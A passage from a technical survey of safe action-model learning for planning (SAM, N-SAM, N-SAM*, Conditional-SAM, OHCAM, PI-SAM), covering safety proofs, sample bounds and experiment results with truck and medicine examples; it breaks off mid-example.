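Juba and colleagues extend their result about the grounded learner to the lifted case, showing that no provably safe model allows more than SAM's. A model is provably safe if it is safe no matter which of the consistent models is true.

The model SAM learns is one of the consistent models, so it could be the true one. If it is, any other model that allows an action in a state where SAM's model forbids it is unsafe.

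SAM's model is itself provably safe, because the safety proof uses only the fact that the true model is consistent with the traces. If *C* is the set of all lifted models that are consistent with the traces, and T(M) is again the set of transitions that M allows, then

T(M_SAM) = ⋂ T(M), taken over all M in C

The model SAM learns allows a transition exactly when all consistent models allow it. Aineto and Scala derive the same model from the structure of the version space. When preconditions are conjunctions, an action has only one most pessimistic consistent set of preconditions but can have several most optimistic ones.

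The argument for E-SAM needs one more step because a set of proxy actions is not itself one of the candidate models. Juba and colleagues show that for every alternative in an unresolved clause, there is a consistent model in which only that alternative is true. A provably safe model must give the correct result in each of these cases, so it can allow the action only where one of the proxies does.

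The theorem compares learners with the same traces and assumptions. Additional knowledge can make *C* smaller, so that a safe model can allow more actions. For example, if an engineer confirms that refrigeration is irrelevant to driving, the learner can safely drop that precondition without waiting to see an unrefrigerated truck driven.

### How many traces SAM needs

The number of traces that SAM needs depends on how many parameter-bound fluents there are, since each of them might be involved in a precondition or an effect. If an action A has arity(A, t) parameters of type t and a fluent F has arity(F, t) of them, there are arity(A, t)^arity(F, t) ways to fill the fluent's positions of that type. Multiplying over the types and adding up over all pairs of fluents and actions gives the total:

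N = Σ_{F,A} ∏_t arity(A, t)^arity(F, t)

Juba and colleagues prove that under injective binding the following number of traces is sufficient for approximate completeness:

m ≥ (1/ε) · (2N ln 3 + ln(1/δ))

The theorem assumes that the training traces come from a planner that has the true model and solves every solvable problem.

The proof follows the second half of the grounded proof, with a different count of the possible models. For each action, each parameter-bound fluent can be a precondition, its negation can be one, or neither can. The same three options exist for effects, so there are 3^(2N) possible models.

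If a model forbids a step in more than a fraction ε of new traces, the probability that it allows every step in the *m* training traces is at most (1 − ε)^m. For the *m* in the theorem, this is at most δ/3^(2N), so the probability that SAM returns any such model is at most δ.

For the truck domain, Juba and colleagues count two fluents, at(?truck, ?place) and on(?package, ?truck). *Move* can use the first in two ways and the second in none, because it has no package. *Load* and *unload* can each use both in one way, so N = 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. For ε = δ = 0.05, this gives

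(1/0.05) · (12 ln 3 + ln 20) ≈ 20 · (13.18 + 3.00) ≈ 323.6

which rounds up to the 324 traces in the paper. But the actions also use a third fluent, at(?package, ?place), which appears in the paper's own table of preconditions and effects. It adds one parameter-bound fluent each for *load* and *unload*, so N is really 8, and the bound is 412 traces:

(1/0.05) · (16 ln 3 + ln 20) ≈ 20 · (17.58 + 3.00) ≈ 411.5

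The bound in the proof can be tightened by counting only preconditions, since effects don't determine whether a model forbids a step. *Move* has two parameter-bound fluents and therefore 3² = 9 possible sets of preconditions, plus the possibility that the action never appears in the traces, which makes 10. *Load* and *unload* have 3³ + 1 = 28 each. That leaves 10 · 28 · 28 = 7,840 cases instead of 3¹⁶ (about 43 million), so 240 traces are enough. This is still a worst-case figure, and in experiments on twelve benchmark domains, SAM recovered the real model from one or two traces.

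SAM's bound does not depend on the number of objects. For the same ε and δ, the grounded bound was 7,258 traces with three places and about 38 million with a hundred, while SAM's bound is 412 in both cases. SAM's bound does grow with the number of parameters. If an action has five parameters for places, a fluent that relates three places can be applied to them in 5³ = 125 ways, and each further place in the fluent multiplies this by five. Fluents in planning domains tend to have few parameters, so *N* usually stays manageable.

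If all traces come from depots with three places, plans for a depot with a hundred places are still sound, but the ε guarantee does not cover the larger depot. SAM may have kept a precondition that always held in the small depots but often fails in the large one.

Mordoch and colleagues proved in 2026 that no safe learner can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

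## Preconditions and effects over numbers: N-SAM

SAM handles only facts that are true or false, so it cannot represent a truck's fuel level as a number. A designer could add a fluent for "has enough fuel", but would then have to know how much is enough, which is part of what the learner should find out. In *Learning Safe Numeric Action Models*, Mordoch, Juba and Stern therefore introduced Numeric SAM (N-SAM), which extends SAM to states that contain numbers.

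In numeric planning, a state assigns a value to each quantity, such as the truck's fuel, as well as true or false to each fluent. Preconditions can compare quantities with numbers, and effects can increase, decrease or replace them. N-SAM assumes that every numeric precondition is a linear inequality and every numeric effect a linear equation:

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b

x′ = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the quantities before the action, and x′ is the value of one of them afterwards. An action may have several such preconditions, all of which must hold. The 2023 algorithm also needs a person to list the quantities that matter for each action, which is much less work than writing the model. N-SAM uses SAM to learn the true-or-false part of the model, and the numeric rules it adds are lifted too.

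### From observed values to a precondition

Suppose an empty truck needs at least 10 litres of fuel to drive from one town to the next, and the traces show it leaving with 20, 35 and 60 litres. N-SAM learns the precondition 20 ≤ fuel ≤ 60. This rules out leaving with 15 litres, although that would be enough. It also rules out 80 litres, because N-SAM is given no information about what fuel is for, and the traces are consistent with a weight limit that a fuller tank would exceed.

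With two quantities, the range becomes an area. Let the truck burn 10 litres per trip plus one litre per tonne of cargo. If *f* is the fuel in litres and *c* the cargo in tonnes, the true precondition is f ≥ 10 + c and the true effect is f′ = f − 10 − c. The traces contain three trips:

| Fuel before | Cargo | Fuel after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 60 | 0 | 50 |
| 40 | 20 | 10 |

N-SAM treats the values before each trip as points and computes their convex hull, the smallest region that contains them all and has no dents or holes. On a sheet of paper, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. Here it is a triangle, and its three sides become the learned preconditions:

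c ≥ 0,  f − c ≥ 20,  f + c ≤ 60

This model allows a trip with 35 litres and 10 tonnes, which appears in no trace. It does not allow 60 litres with 20 tonnes, although that trip needs only 30 litres. A learner that kept a separate range for each quantity would allow it, since the traces contain both 60 litres and 20 tonnes. But it would also allow a trip with 20 litres and 20 tonnes, on which the truck would run out of fuel.

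The worked example in *Learning Safe Numeric Action Models* has a misprint. For observations at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the last inequality should be f₁ + f₂ ≤ 1, not f₁ + f₂ ≤ 2. The printed version would admit (1, 1), which lies outside the convex hull of the observations.

### Effects by regression

To learn how a trip changes the fuel, N-SAM writes one equation per observation and solves for the unknown coefficients, which is linear regression. The three trips give

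10 = w₀ + 20w₁
50 = w₀ + 60w₁
10 = w₀ + 40w₁ + 20w₂

The only solution is w₀ = −10, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, so the learned effect is f′ = f − 10 − c, as in the true model. With *n* quantities there are *n* + 1 unknowns, so N-SAM needs *n* + 1 independent equations.

The safety proof uses the fact that every point *s* in the hull is a weighted average of observed states, s = λ₁s₁ + … + λₘsₘ, where the weights are not negative and add up to 1. If a·sᵢ ≤ b for every observed state, then

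a·s = λ₁(a·s₁) + … + λₘ(a·sₘ) ≤ b

The observed states satisfied all the real preconditions, so *s* does too. The same averaging argument applies to the effects, because two linear equations that agree at all the observed states also agree at every weighted average of them. If the learned equation is off by at most ε at the observed states, it is off by at most ε anywhere in the hull, but the error can be larger outside it.

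### Why the region cannot be larger

No provably safe model allows more than SAM's, and the same argument applies to the hull if we replace literals with the linear inequalities that define its sides. All the observed states satisfy these inequalities, so any of them could be a real precondition, and an action taken outside the hull could fail.

*Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning* (Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues, 2026) proved that if preconditions are conjunctions of linear inequalities, no number of recorded failures enlarges the region that is provably safe. For example, suppose the log also shows that the empty truck could not complete the trip with 5 litres. The minimum must then be above 5 and at most 20, so 15 litres may still be too little.

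The proof takes the hull of the successes as a candidate for the true precondition. The hull is itself a conjunction of linear inequalities and contains every success. It contains no failure, because every state in it satisfies the real preconditions. The candidate therefore fits the whole log, failures included. If it is the true precondition, the action cannot be applied outside the hull, so a safe learner must not allow it there. The same paper also describes a second, optimistic model, trained using failures, which may propose actions that do not work.

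The theorem depends on allowing a rule to be a conjunction of several inequalities. If the empty truck's rule were known to be a single inequality, the failure at 5 litres would prove that the rule sets a minimum, since a maximum that permits 60 also permits 5. The learner could then safely allow 80 litres. With conjunctions, the rule could set both a minimum and a maximum, and the failure gives no information about the maximum.

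### When no number of traces is enough

SAM has a formula for how many traces are sufficient under any distribution of problems, but N-SAM does not. Mordoch, Juba and Stern show that a safe learner with such a guarantee could also learn numeric conditions from positive examples alone without ever accepting a wrong case. Paul Goldberg proved in 1992 that this is impossible, even for a single linear inequality over two quantities.

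The difficulty arises, for example, at a depot where the dispatcher gives each truck 20 + c²/10 litres of fuel for *c* tonnes of cargo. This is always enough, and drivers cannot change the fuel or the cargo afterwards. Plotted as fuel against cargo, the departures lie on a curve that bends upwards, and no point on such a curve is a weighted average of other points on it. Every departure with a new cargo weight therefore lies outside the convex hull of the earlier ones. If the weights vary continuously, then with probability 1 the learned model does not allow the next trip, however many traces it was learned from. No other provably safe learner can do better. If cargo comes only in whole tonnes, the traces will eventually include every weight, but the learner may need examples of nearly all of them.

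The problem disappears if each condition concerns only one quantity. The learner can then keep a separate range for each quantity, and it wrongly refuses a state only when a value falls below the lowest or above the highest it has seen. For one quantity and ε = δ = 5%, a calculation like the one for unseen actions gives (2/ε) ln(2/δ), or 148 independent observations. Keeping separate ranges is unsafe if a condition involves more than one quantity, as in the example of the truck with 20 litres and 20 tonnes.

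Computing the hull can also be slow. The running time is polynomial in the number of observations for a fixed number of quantities, but it grows exponentially with the number of quantities. In the worst case, a hull around *T* points in *n* dimensions has on the order of T^⌊n/2⌋/⌊n/2⌋! sides, or about 1.7 million for 80 points and eight quantities.

### Too few independent observations: N-SAM*

N-SAM needs n + 1 observations that do not all lie in a common flat subspace. For two quantities, this means three points that are not on one line. If the traces contained only the two trips without cargo, N-SAM would leave *move* out of its model, even though the action worked both times.

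N-SAM can learn conditions that involve products or squares of quantities by treating each product or square as a further quantity, but it then needs many more independent observations. In Zenotravel, a benchmark about air travel, an action can involve nine quantities. Adding their 36 pairwise products and nine squares gives 54, so N-SAM needs 55 independent observations before it can use the action.

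Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Numeric-SAM for Learning with Few Observations*, removed this requirement. Their algorithm, N-SAM*, includes every action that occurs in the traces, even if it occurs only once. If there are too few independent observations, it works as follows:

1. Subtract the first observed state from all the others, so that it becomes the origin.
2. Find the directions in which the observations differ from it, and a set of directions perpendicular to those. The algorithm does this with the Gram–Schmidt process, a standard procedure in linear algebra.
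3. Require any new state to match the first observation in all the perpendicular directions.
4. Compute the convex hull within the directions in which the observations differ, and add its sides as preconditions.
5. Accept any linear equations for the effects that reproduce the data exactly, even if other equations would do so too.

From the two trips without cargo, N-SAM* learns the preconditions c = 0 and 20 ≤ f ≤ 60. The data fit the effect f′ = f − 10 + kc for any number *k*, so regression cannot determine how cargo affects consumption. This does not matter, because the preconditions require c = 0, and all these equations then give the same result. After only the first trip, the model would allow just one numeric state, 20 litres and no cargo.

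Mordoch and colleagues give an example from Farmland, a benchmark in which workers move between farms. The action *move-slow* involves three quantities: the number of workers at each of the two farms and a running cost. In the three recorded uses, the destination was always empty. N-SAM would need a fourth observation before allowing the action, while N-SAM* allows it but only if the destination is empty. The action actually requires just one worker at the farm of origin. The argument that no provably safe model can allow more than the hull also applies to flat regions like this one.

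An equality learned in this way can also make a wrong effect harmless. While testing their 2026 learner on a task from the game Minecraft, Mordoch and colleagues noticed that it had learned the wrong effect for crafting sticks. The action adds four sticks to the inventory, but in training the agent had always started with none, so the regression produced an effect that sets the number to four. The safe model also required the inventory to contain no sticks, so its predictions were still correct. The optimistic model lacked this precondition and predicted the wrong number whenever the agent already had some.

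### Experiments

Mordoch, Juba and Stern tested N-SAM on nine benchmarks with at most 51 traces each. They gave the learned models to two established numeric planners with a 60-second time limit. In an expanded version of the N-SAM* paper, Mordoch and colleagues used up to 80 traces and allowed each planner 30 minutes. They also compared their algorithms with PlanMiner, which searches for formulas that fit the data and can handle noise but does not guarantee safety.

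The table combines results from the two studies. The first column of figures shows N-SAM's coverage in the earlier study. The other columns, from the later study, show the share of valid uses of actions that the N-SAM* model allowed after 80 traces, and the share of test problems for which PlanMiner's model led to a plan that could not be executed.

| Domain | N-SAM: problems solved | N-SAM*: valid uses allowed | PlanMiner: plans that fail |
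|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 80% | 64% | 31% |
| Depots | 93% | 36% | 4% |
| Driverlog (linear) | 97% | 52% | 0% |
| Farmland | 98% | 35% | 75% |
| Rovers | 38% | 44% | 36% |
| Sailing | 81% | 31% | 100% |
| Satellite | 66% | 13% | 1% |
| Zenotravel | 94% | 65% | 1% |

N-SAM and N-SAM* produced no plan that failed in this way. Their models often ruled out most valid uses of an action, yet N-SAM's coverage was above 60% in every domain except Rovers. A planner needs only one route to the goal. The traces came from the same kinds of planner that later used the models, so they probably included many of the routes these planners tend to find. Coverage could be lower if the traces came from a source that tends to take different routes.

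PlanMiner usually solved more problems in Depots, Driverlog and Rovers, and far fewer in Counters, Farmland, Sailing and Zenotravel. In Farmland, its model allowed 90% of the valid uses of actions, but 43% of the uses it allowed were invalid. In Zenotravel, the planners declared at least 95% of the problems unsolvable, so few plans failed. PlanMiner had wrongly learned, for example, that refuelling adds a full tank to whatever fuel is left, instead of filling the tank to capacity. It produced no model for a tenth domain, based on Minecraft.

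The difference between N-SAM and N-SAM* was small in most domains. It was largest in Zenotravel, where N-SAM* solved 75% of the test problems from a few traces and N-SAM solved none. In that domain, the experimenters had specified the relevant quantities and products for both algorithms, because their software for computing hulls handles at most eight dimensions.

An irrelevant quantity raises the number of observations N-SAM needs, and the hull also restricts that quantity to the values in the traces. If the learner had to consider a truck's odometer, for instance, it would forbid driving beyond the highest recorded mileage. In the original version of the N-SAM* paper, a list of relevant quantities raised the solving rate in Depots by more than 40%. Without the list, N-SAM solved no problems in Driverlog or Satellite, while N-SAM* solved more than half in Driverlog and about a tenth in Satellite.

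In the 2023 experiments, additional traces made planners less likely to declare a problem unsolvable but more likely to run out of time, because a more permissive model gives them more possibilities to search. The hull can also gain sides as observations accumulate, so each precondition takes longer to check. In the 2026 experiments with NOAM, planners using the safe model ran out of time on 61% of the Satellite problems and declared only 15% unsolvable.

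### Numerical error

The safety proof assumes exact measurements and exact arithmetic. A single misread gauge can make the learned model unsafe. If the log records 5 litres of fuel for a truck that left with 25, the hull extends down to 5, and a later plan may strand a truck. Even with perfect sensors, the arithmetic is inexact because computers round the results of regressions and the coefficients of the hull's sides.

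To allow for small errors, Mordoch, Juba and Stern call a model ε-safe if it permits actions only where they work and its predictions of the resulting states are off by at most ε. They conclude that a plan's total error is at most ε times its length, which is true if actions only add or subtract fixed amounts. But an action that doubles a quantity also doubles any existing error in it, so the error can reach 1,023ε after ten such actions.

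Errors also affect whether the next action is possible. If the model predicts exactly as much fuel as a trip requires and the truck has slightly less, the trip fails. In the expanded N-SAM* paper, Mordoch and colleagues therefore add the assumption that every recorded state lies inside the true precondition by a margin of at least ε times the length of the longest plan. If errors merely add up, the actions in a plan then remain executable. The learner cannot check this assumption because the true boundary is unknown. Shrinking the learner's own hull by the same margin would give the same protection without the assumption, but it would eliminate the flat regions that N-SAM* relies on, because they have no thickness.

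A margin does not protect numeric goals. If the goal is to finish with exactly 10 litres, any prediction error can cause the plan to miss it. In the 2026 experiments, plans for 4% of the Farmland problems ran to the end but missed their numeric goals because of such errors.

The planners and the plan validator used a tolerance of 0.1, so the finding that no plan failed holds only to that precision. In a separate test on Zenotravel, Mordoch and colleagues varied the number of decimal places in the learned models and found that using eight instead of four did not noticeably increase coverage.

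## Conditional effects and disjunctive preconditions: Conditional-SAM

SAM and N-SAM assume that all of an action's effects occur every time it is executed. A flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction only in patients with a rare blood type does not fit this assumption. The reaction is a conditional effect, meaning that its result (the patient has a reaction) occurs only if its antecedent (the patient has the rare blood type) holds when the action is executed. Mordoch, Scala and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*, use this example to introduce Conditional-SAM, a safe learner for actions with conditional effects.

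Some effects also apply to objects that are not among the action's parameters. Mordoch, Stern and colleagues (2023) describe an action that empties a truck, in a workshop paper also called *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*. The action's only parameters are the truck and the place, but every package on board ends up at that place. This effect is universally quantified, because it applies to all objects that meet a condition. SAM cannot learn it, since SAM describes effects only in terms of the action's parameters.

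A disjunctive precondition is met when at least one of several conditions holds. For example, a driver can open the depot gate with a key or a code. SAM assumes instead that all of an action's preconditions must hold.

A model can be rewritten without conditional effects, but Stern and Juba warn that the result can be much larger. For example, emptying a truck in one step would take a separate action for each combination of packages on board, or 1,024 actions for ten packages. A learner also cannot change how the people who recorded the traces described the actions.

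### Effects whose condition never arose

SAM can safely miss an effect of an action, because any effect it misses is among the preconditions it learns for that action. This argument fails for conditional effects, which may be missing from the traces because their antecedents never held.

Suppose the records cover four flu patients and include whether each has the rare blood type, is sleep-deprived, or has an allergic reaction.

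| Patient | Blood type | Sleep | Reaction before | Reaction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | common | rested | no | no |
| 2 | common | deprived | no | no |
| 3 | rare | rested | yes | yes |
| 4 | rare | rested | no | yes |

From the first three patients, SAM would learn that the medicine requires only that the patient have the flu, and that it never causes a reaction. Patient 3 has the rare blood type, so SAM drops the requirement for a common blood type. But this patient was already having a reaction, so SAM could not learn from the case that the medicine causes one. The model would predict no reaction for patient 4. A safe learner must forbid the medicine for such patients until it can predict what will happen to them.

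### How Conditional-SAM works

Conditional-SAM makes three assumptions. The traces are complete and free of errors, as for SAM. Each result of an action has at most one antecedent, so the reaction cannot have two alternative causes. Finally, no antecedent has more than *n* literals, where *n* is a number that a person supplies in advance. For each action, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with all literals as preconditions. For each literal that could be a result, list every conjunction of up to *n* literals as a candidate antecedent, and add the candidate "no condition", which stands for an effect that always occurs.
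2. Go through the recorded transitions:
   - Delete every precondition that was false before the action, as in SAM.
   - If a literal is false after the action, delete all its candidate antecedents that held before the action. Had one of them been real, the literal would now be true.
   - If a literal changes from false to true, mark it as a confirmed result and delete all its candidates that did not hold before the action.
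3. Turn the remaining candidates into effects and further preconditions:
   - If a literal is not a confirmed result, allow the action only if the literal already holds or none of its candidates does.
   - If it is confirmed and has one candidate left, add the conditional effect.
   - If it is confirmed and has several candidates left, add an effect that requires all of them. Allow the action only if the literal already holds, none of the candidates holds, or all of them do.

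If *n* = 1 and we ignore the flu, the reaction starts with seven candidate antecedents: the two values of each of the three facts, and "no condition". Patient 1 eliminates four of them, which leaves the rare blood type, sleep deprivation and an existing reaction. Patient 2 eliminates sleep deprivation. Patient 3 eliminates nothing, so the learner adds the precondition that the patient must have the common blood type or already be having a reaction. Patient 4 confirms that the reaction is an effect of the action and, having had no existing reaction, eliminates that candidate, which leaves only the rare blood type.

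The learned model now allows the medicine for rested patients with the rare blood type, and it predicts their reaction. A planner can avoid the reaction if the goal rules it out. The model still forbids the medicine for sleep-deprived patients with the rare blood type, because the learner applies the same procedure to every literal and nothing in the records rules out, for instance, that the medicine cures sleep deprivation in people with this blood type.

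If the records had contained only patient 1 and a patient who was sleep-deprived, had the rare blood type, and developed a reaction, two candidates would remain. The model would then allow the medicine only for patients with both risk factors or neither. It would also require that they not already be having a reaction, because neither recorded patient was having one when given the medicine.

Universally quantified effects need extra variables that stand for objects outside the action's parameters, and a person has to specify how many. In Miconic, a benchmark about a lift, stopping at a floor lets out every passenger on board who wants to go there. A single stop can provide a lot of evidence about this effect because each passenger is a separate test of the candidate antecedents.

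### Safety and the number of traces

Mordoch and colleagues prove that the learned model is safe under these assumptions. The elimination steps always keep the real antecedent of an effect or an equivalent one. The result therefore doesn't occur if none of the remaining candidates holds, and it does occur if all of them hold. The added preconditions allow the action only in these two cases or when the literal is already true, so that the effect makes no difference. The published proof omits confirmed results with several candidates, but the same reasoning applies to them.

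The cost comes from the number of candidates. With ten fluents there are 20 literals, and each possible result has 1 + 20 = 21 candidate antecedents of at most one literal. Allowing two literals adds 190 pairs, and allowing three adds 1,140 triples. For a fixed *n*, the running time is polynomial, but it grows roughly with |F|ⁿ⁺¹, where |F| is the number of fluents. With |A| actions, the following number of traces is sufficient for approximate completeness:

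m ≥ (1/ε) · (ln 3 · |F||A| + 2 ln 2 · |F||A| · (2e|F|/n)ⁿ + ln(1/δ))

Here *e* is the base of the natural logarithm. The table gives the results for one action, ten fluents and ε = δ = 5%.

| Largest antecedent | Candidates per result | Sufficient traces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 literal | 21 | about 15,000 |
| 2 literals | 211 | about 205,000 |
| 3 literals | 1,351 | about 1.65 million |

Without conditional effects, SAM's formula gives 500 traces for the same action. These are worst-case figures, as with the earlier learners, and far fewer traces were enough in the experiments.

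No safe learner can avoid this growth altogether. Mordoch and colleagues prove this with an artificial domain, which can be retold with medicines. Every patient has exactly *n* out of many risk factors and already suffers from all possible side effects except one. The goal is to cure the patient without causing the missing side effect. Unless the records include a case with the same medicine, risk factors and missing side effect, the medicine might cause that side effect in this patient. A safe learner must therefore refuse to prescribe it, so it needs to have seen most combinations to solve most problems.

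The number of traces this requires is proportional to |F||A|(|F|/3n)ⁿ/ε, so it grows with the same power of |F| as the upper bound. In this sense, Conditional-SAM is optimal for any fixed *n*, although the gap between the bounds grows about 16-fold with each additional literal. Without a limit on *n*, the number of traces can grow exponentially with the number of fluents.

### Disjunctive preconditions

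Juba and colleagues point out that SAM can learn disjunctive preconditions if the number of alternatives is limited. A *k*-CNF is a condition made up of clauses (lists of alternatives, as in E-SAM) with at most *k* literals each. The learner starts with all such clauses as preconditions. After each observed execution of the action, it deletes the clauses whose literals were all false beforehand. It never deletes a clause of the real precondition, so the result is safe for the same reason as in SAM, which is the case *k* = 1.

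In the earlier truck example, the grounded learner would have been wrong if driving from A to B required the package to be at A or on the truck. With true-or-false facts and *k* = 2, the learner keeps that clause after the first two traces because it was true in both. It removes the clause after the third trace, in which the truck leaves A while the package is at B.

This protection makes the learner more restrictive. Ten fluents give 20 clauses of one literal, 200 of at most two and 1,160 of at most three, excluding those that are always true. According to Juba and colleagues, allowing clauses of *k* literals raises the main term of SAM's sample bound to the *k*-th power, and the running time increases similarly.

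The learned model allows an action in a state only if, for every group of *k* fluents, some recorded execution of the action started with the same values for that group. Otherwise, the preconditions still include the clause that excludes that combination of values. For *k* = 1, each value must have occurred before, but the values may come from different executions. For *k* = 2, each pair of values must have occurred together in one execution.

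If *k* equals the number of fluents, disjunction is unrestricted, and a safe model can allow an action only in states where it has already been seen to succeed. For any other state, a single clause can exclude that state alone, so it is consistent with all the records. Since one consistent model then forbids the action there, no provably safe model can allow it. Recorded failures would not help, because a precondition that admits only the recorded successes is consistent with them too. With 50 fluents there are about 10¹⁵ states, so the learner could do little more than repeat what it has seen. Optimistic models avoid this problem because they allow an action wherever some consistent model does.

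Limiting the number of alternatives is not enough for numeric conditions. In their work on numeric planning, Mordoch and colleagues give "x + 3y < 7 or 7x − 5y > 13" as an example of a condition that no safe learner can learn with a guarantee of approximate completeness.

Antecedents can be disjunctive too. If either the rare blood type or sleep deprivation can cause a reaction, a reaction in a rested patient does not show that sleep deprivation is harmless. Conditional-SAM's last elimination rule would wrongly rule out sleep deprivation as a cause in this case, so the algorithm assumes that each result has a single antecedent. Mordoch and colleagues sketched a version without this assumption, in which the candidates are combinations of clauses, but they did not implement it because it would require too much computation.

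### Experiments with Conditional-SAM

Mordoch and colleagues tested Conditional-SAM on six benchmark domains, splitting up to 100 traces per domain between learning and testing. Using the learned models, with 60 seconds per problem, the established planners Fast Downward and Fast-Forward solved all test problems in Satellite, Maintenance and Miconic. In Maintenance, one trace was enough. In the earlier workshop paper, they reported that a model learned from one Satellite trace was enough to solve 70% of the test problems, and a model learned from 31 traces was enough to solve all of them.

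The planners solved few or none of the problems in the other three domains. In CityCar, which is about building roads, they solved 25% and ran out of time on the rest. In Briefcase, where moving a briefcase also moves everything inside it, they solved 16% according to the results table and 19% according to the text. The system stopped the planner on 59% of the Briefcase problems for using too much memory or other resources. They solved none of the problems in Nurikabe, a tile puzzle with antecedents of three literals.

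Mordoch and colleagues suspect that this happened in CityCar and Briefcase because the added preconditions were too complex for the planners. The models were not too restrictive, since they allowed at least 99% of the valid uses of actions in the recorded states and the planners never declared a problem unsolvable. In CityCar, the planners solved more problems after one trace than after many, because the first model did not yet include the action of destroying a road, which has universal effects.

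The published algorithm also produces preconditions that lengthen the model without restricting anything. With *n* = 2, for example, it can never distinguish the antecedent "rare blood type" from "rare blood type and no reaction yet", because a new reaction can only appear in a patient who has none. It therefore adds the precondition that the patient already has a reaction, or has the common blood type, or has the rare blood type and no reaction. Every patient satisfies this precondition, but the planner still has to process it.

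### OHCAM: learning by trying actions

*Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents Online Hypothesis-Driven Conditional Action Model Learning (OHCAM), a learner that chooses its own experiments. For each possible effect, OHCAM starts with three hypotheses: the action never changes the literal, always makes it true, or always makes it false. It adds a condition to a hypothesis only if the longer version could explain the data better than the best hypothesis so far. Each extra condition makes a hypothesis ten times less probable at the outset, and each wrong prediction lowers its probability further.

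To choose an action, OHCAM simulates short sequences of actions and looks for the one for which the plausible hypotheses' predictions differ most. It then executes the first action of that sequence and updates the probabilities. At the end, it returns the most probable model.

OHCAM avoids listing all candidates in advance. In Nurikabe, Conditional-SAM generated about 637,000 hypotheses with a limit of three literals. OHCAM found an effect with three conditions while generating fewer hypotheses than Conditional-SAM did with a limit of one.

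Jewett and colleagues compared the two learners on the same six domains, with 100 actions for learning and ten harder problems for testing. OHCAM chose its own actions, while Conditional-SAM learned from the traces of a planner that knew the true model, with some random actions mixed in. Conditional-SAM also received the correct limit of three literals and the types of the extra variables.

| Domain | OHCAM: problems solved | Conditional-SAM: problems solved |
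|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 96% | 100% |
| Maintenance | 100% | 98% |
| Briefcase | 100% | 60% |
| Miconic | 100% | 82% |
| CityCar | 70% | 10% |
| Nurikabe | 96% | 0% |

Jewett and colleagues write that Conditional-SAM's conditions were too restrictive in the larger domains because its safety requirement means it needs more data. Their other measurements only partly support this explanation. In Nurikabe, the model it learned allowed every valid action in the test data, but the planner solved no problems. They also note that complex preconditions often made the planner run out of time, which agrees with the 2024 experiments.

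In CityCar, 99.9% of the actions that Conditional-SAM's model allowed were valid. A safe model would reach 100%, so either the domain violates one of the algorithm's assumptions or the software doesn't follow the algorithm exactly.

OHCAM gives up the safety guarantee, both during and after learning. After the first three flu patients, the most probable hypothesis is that the medicine never causes a reaction, since this is the simplest explanation of the data. Conditional-SAM would forbid giving the medicine to a patient with the rare blood type and no reaction. OHCAM might give it to this patient because its hypotheses predict different outcomes.

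Jewett and colleagues also tested OHCAM on a robot arm that stacked magnetic blocks and cleaned plates. A human supervised all the experiments because some actions could have put excessive force on the robot's joints. About 5% of the actions failed or produced misleading observations. After 250 actions in each domain, OHCAM's models solved all 15 test tasks. With Conditional-SAM's model, the planner found no plan for any of the block tasks. A single wrong observation can make Conditional-SAM permanently delete the real antecedent, whereas in OHCAM it only makes the correct hypothesis less probable.

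## Missing observations and random outcomes: PI-SAM, EPI-SAM and SAM+

The learners described so far need traces that record every fluent correctly and actions whose outcomes depend only on the state. In practice, logs often have gaps where a camera recorded nothing, actions sometimes have different outcomes under the same conditions, and sensors make errors. Safe learning is still possible when logs have gaps, but it needs more data. When outcomes are random, it can guarantee only a probability of success, and with some kinds of sensor noise it can't provide any useful guarantee.

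### How a hidden value breaks the rules

Suppose a log shows a truck and a package at B, and an agent loads the package. The log records that the package is not on the truck before the action. The truck's sensor fails afterwards, so the log has no value for whether the package is on the truck after the action.

SAM's first rule deletes "the package is on the truck" from the preconditions of *load*, because it was false before a successful load. The rule for learning effects requires an observation of the fact becoming true, but its value after loading is missing. The resulting model allows loading and predicts that the truck will still be empty afterwards. Both inferences are valid, but SAM's safety proof also requires every missed effect to remain among the preconditions, where it is harmless. Here the learner deleted the precondition without learning the effect.

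*Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability* (Le, Juba and Stern, 2024) fixes this with an algorithm called Partial Information SAM (PI-SAM). It applies SAM's rules to a literal only if the log shows its value both immediately before and after the action. In the example, PI-SAM keeps both "on the truck" and "not on the truck" as preconditions, so the model does not allow *load* until some record shows the literal's value before and after the action.

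The safety proof then works as before, because any record that leads PI-SAM to delete a literal from the preconditions also shows whether the action made it true. The proof holds for any pattern of missing values, as long as the observed values are correct. The running time is proportional to the number of transitions times the number of fluents.

### How much may be hidden

The pattern of gaps does affect how much PI-SAM can learn. If a fluent is never visible, any action might require it to be true or to be false, so no provably safe model can allow an action that the fluent might concern. (A fluent that the designer left out of the vocabulary altogether is more dangerous, because the learner does not know to be cautious about it.)

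Le and colleagues therefore assume bounded concealment, a condition adapted from earlier work by Loizos Michael. Whenever an agent takes an action while some literal that is not a precondition is false, the log must show that literal's value before and after the action with probability at least η. With |A| actions and |F| fluents, the following number of traces is then sufficient for approximate completeness:

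m ≥ (1/(εη)) · (2 ln 3 · |A||F| + ln(1/δ))

This is SAM's bound divided by η. If each value is observed independently with probability *v*, both values are observed with probability *v*², so η = *v*². The paper's example mistakenly gives η as the square of the probability that a value is hidden. For the truck domain with ε = δ = 5%, SAM's bound was 412 traces. Dividing by η raises this to about 4,600 if 30% of the values are observed, and to about 41,000 if 10% are.

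Observations need not be missing at random, but PI-SAM fails with some regular patterns of gaps. If a camera takes a picture only after every second action, no action ever has a visible state both before and after it. Then η is zero, and PI-SAM's model allows no actions, however long the log is.

### EPI-SAM: combining evidence from different records

PI-SAM ignores a lot of usable evidence. Imagine three records of trucks driving from one place to another, with a fluent for whether the truck is refrigerated:

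1. The truck is not refrigerated before the trip. The value afterwards is hidden.
2. The value before the trip is hidden. The truck is not refrigerated afterwards.
3. The value before the trip is hidden. The truck is refrigerated afterwards.

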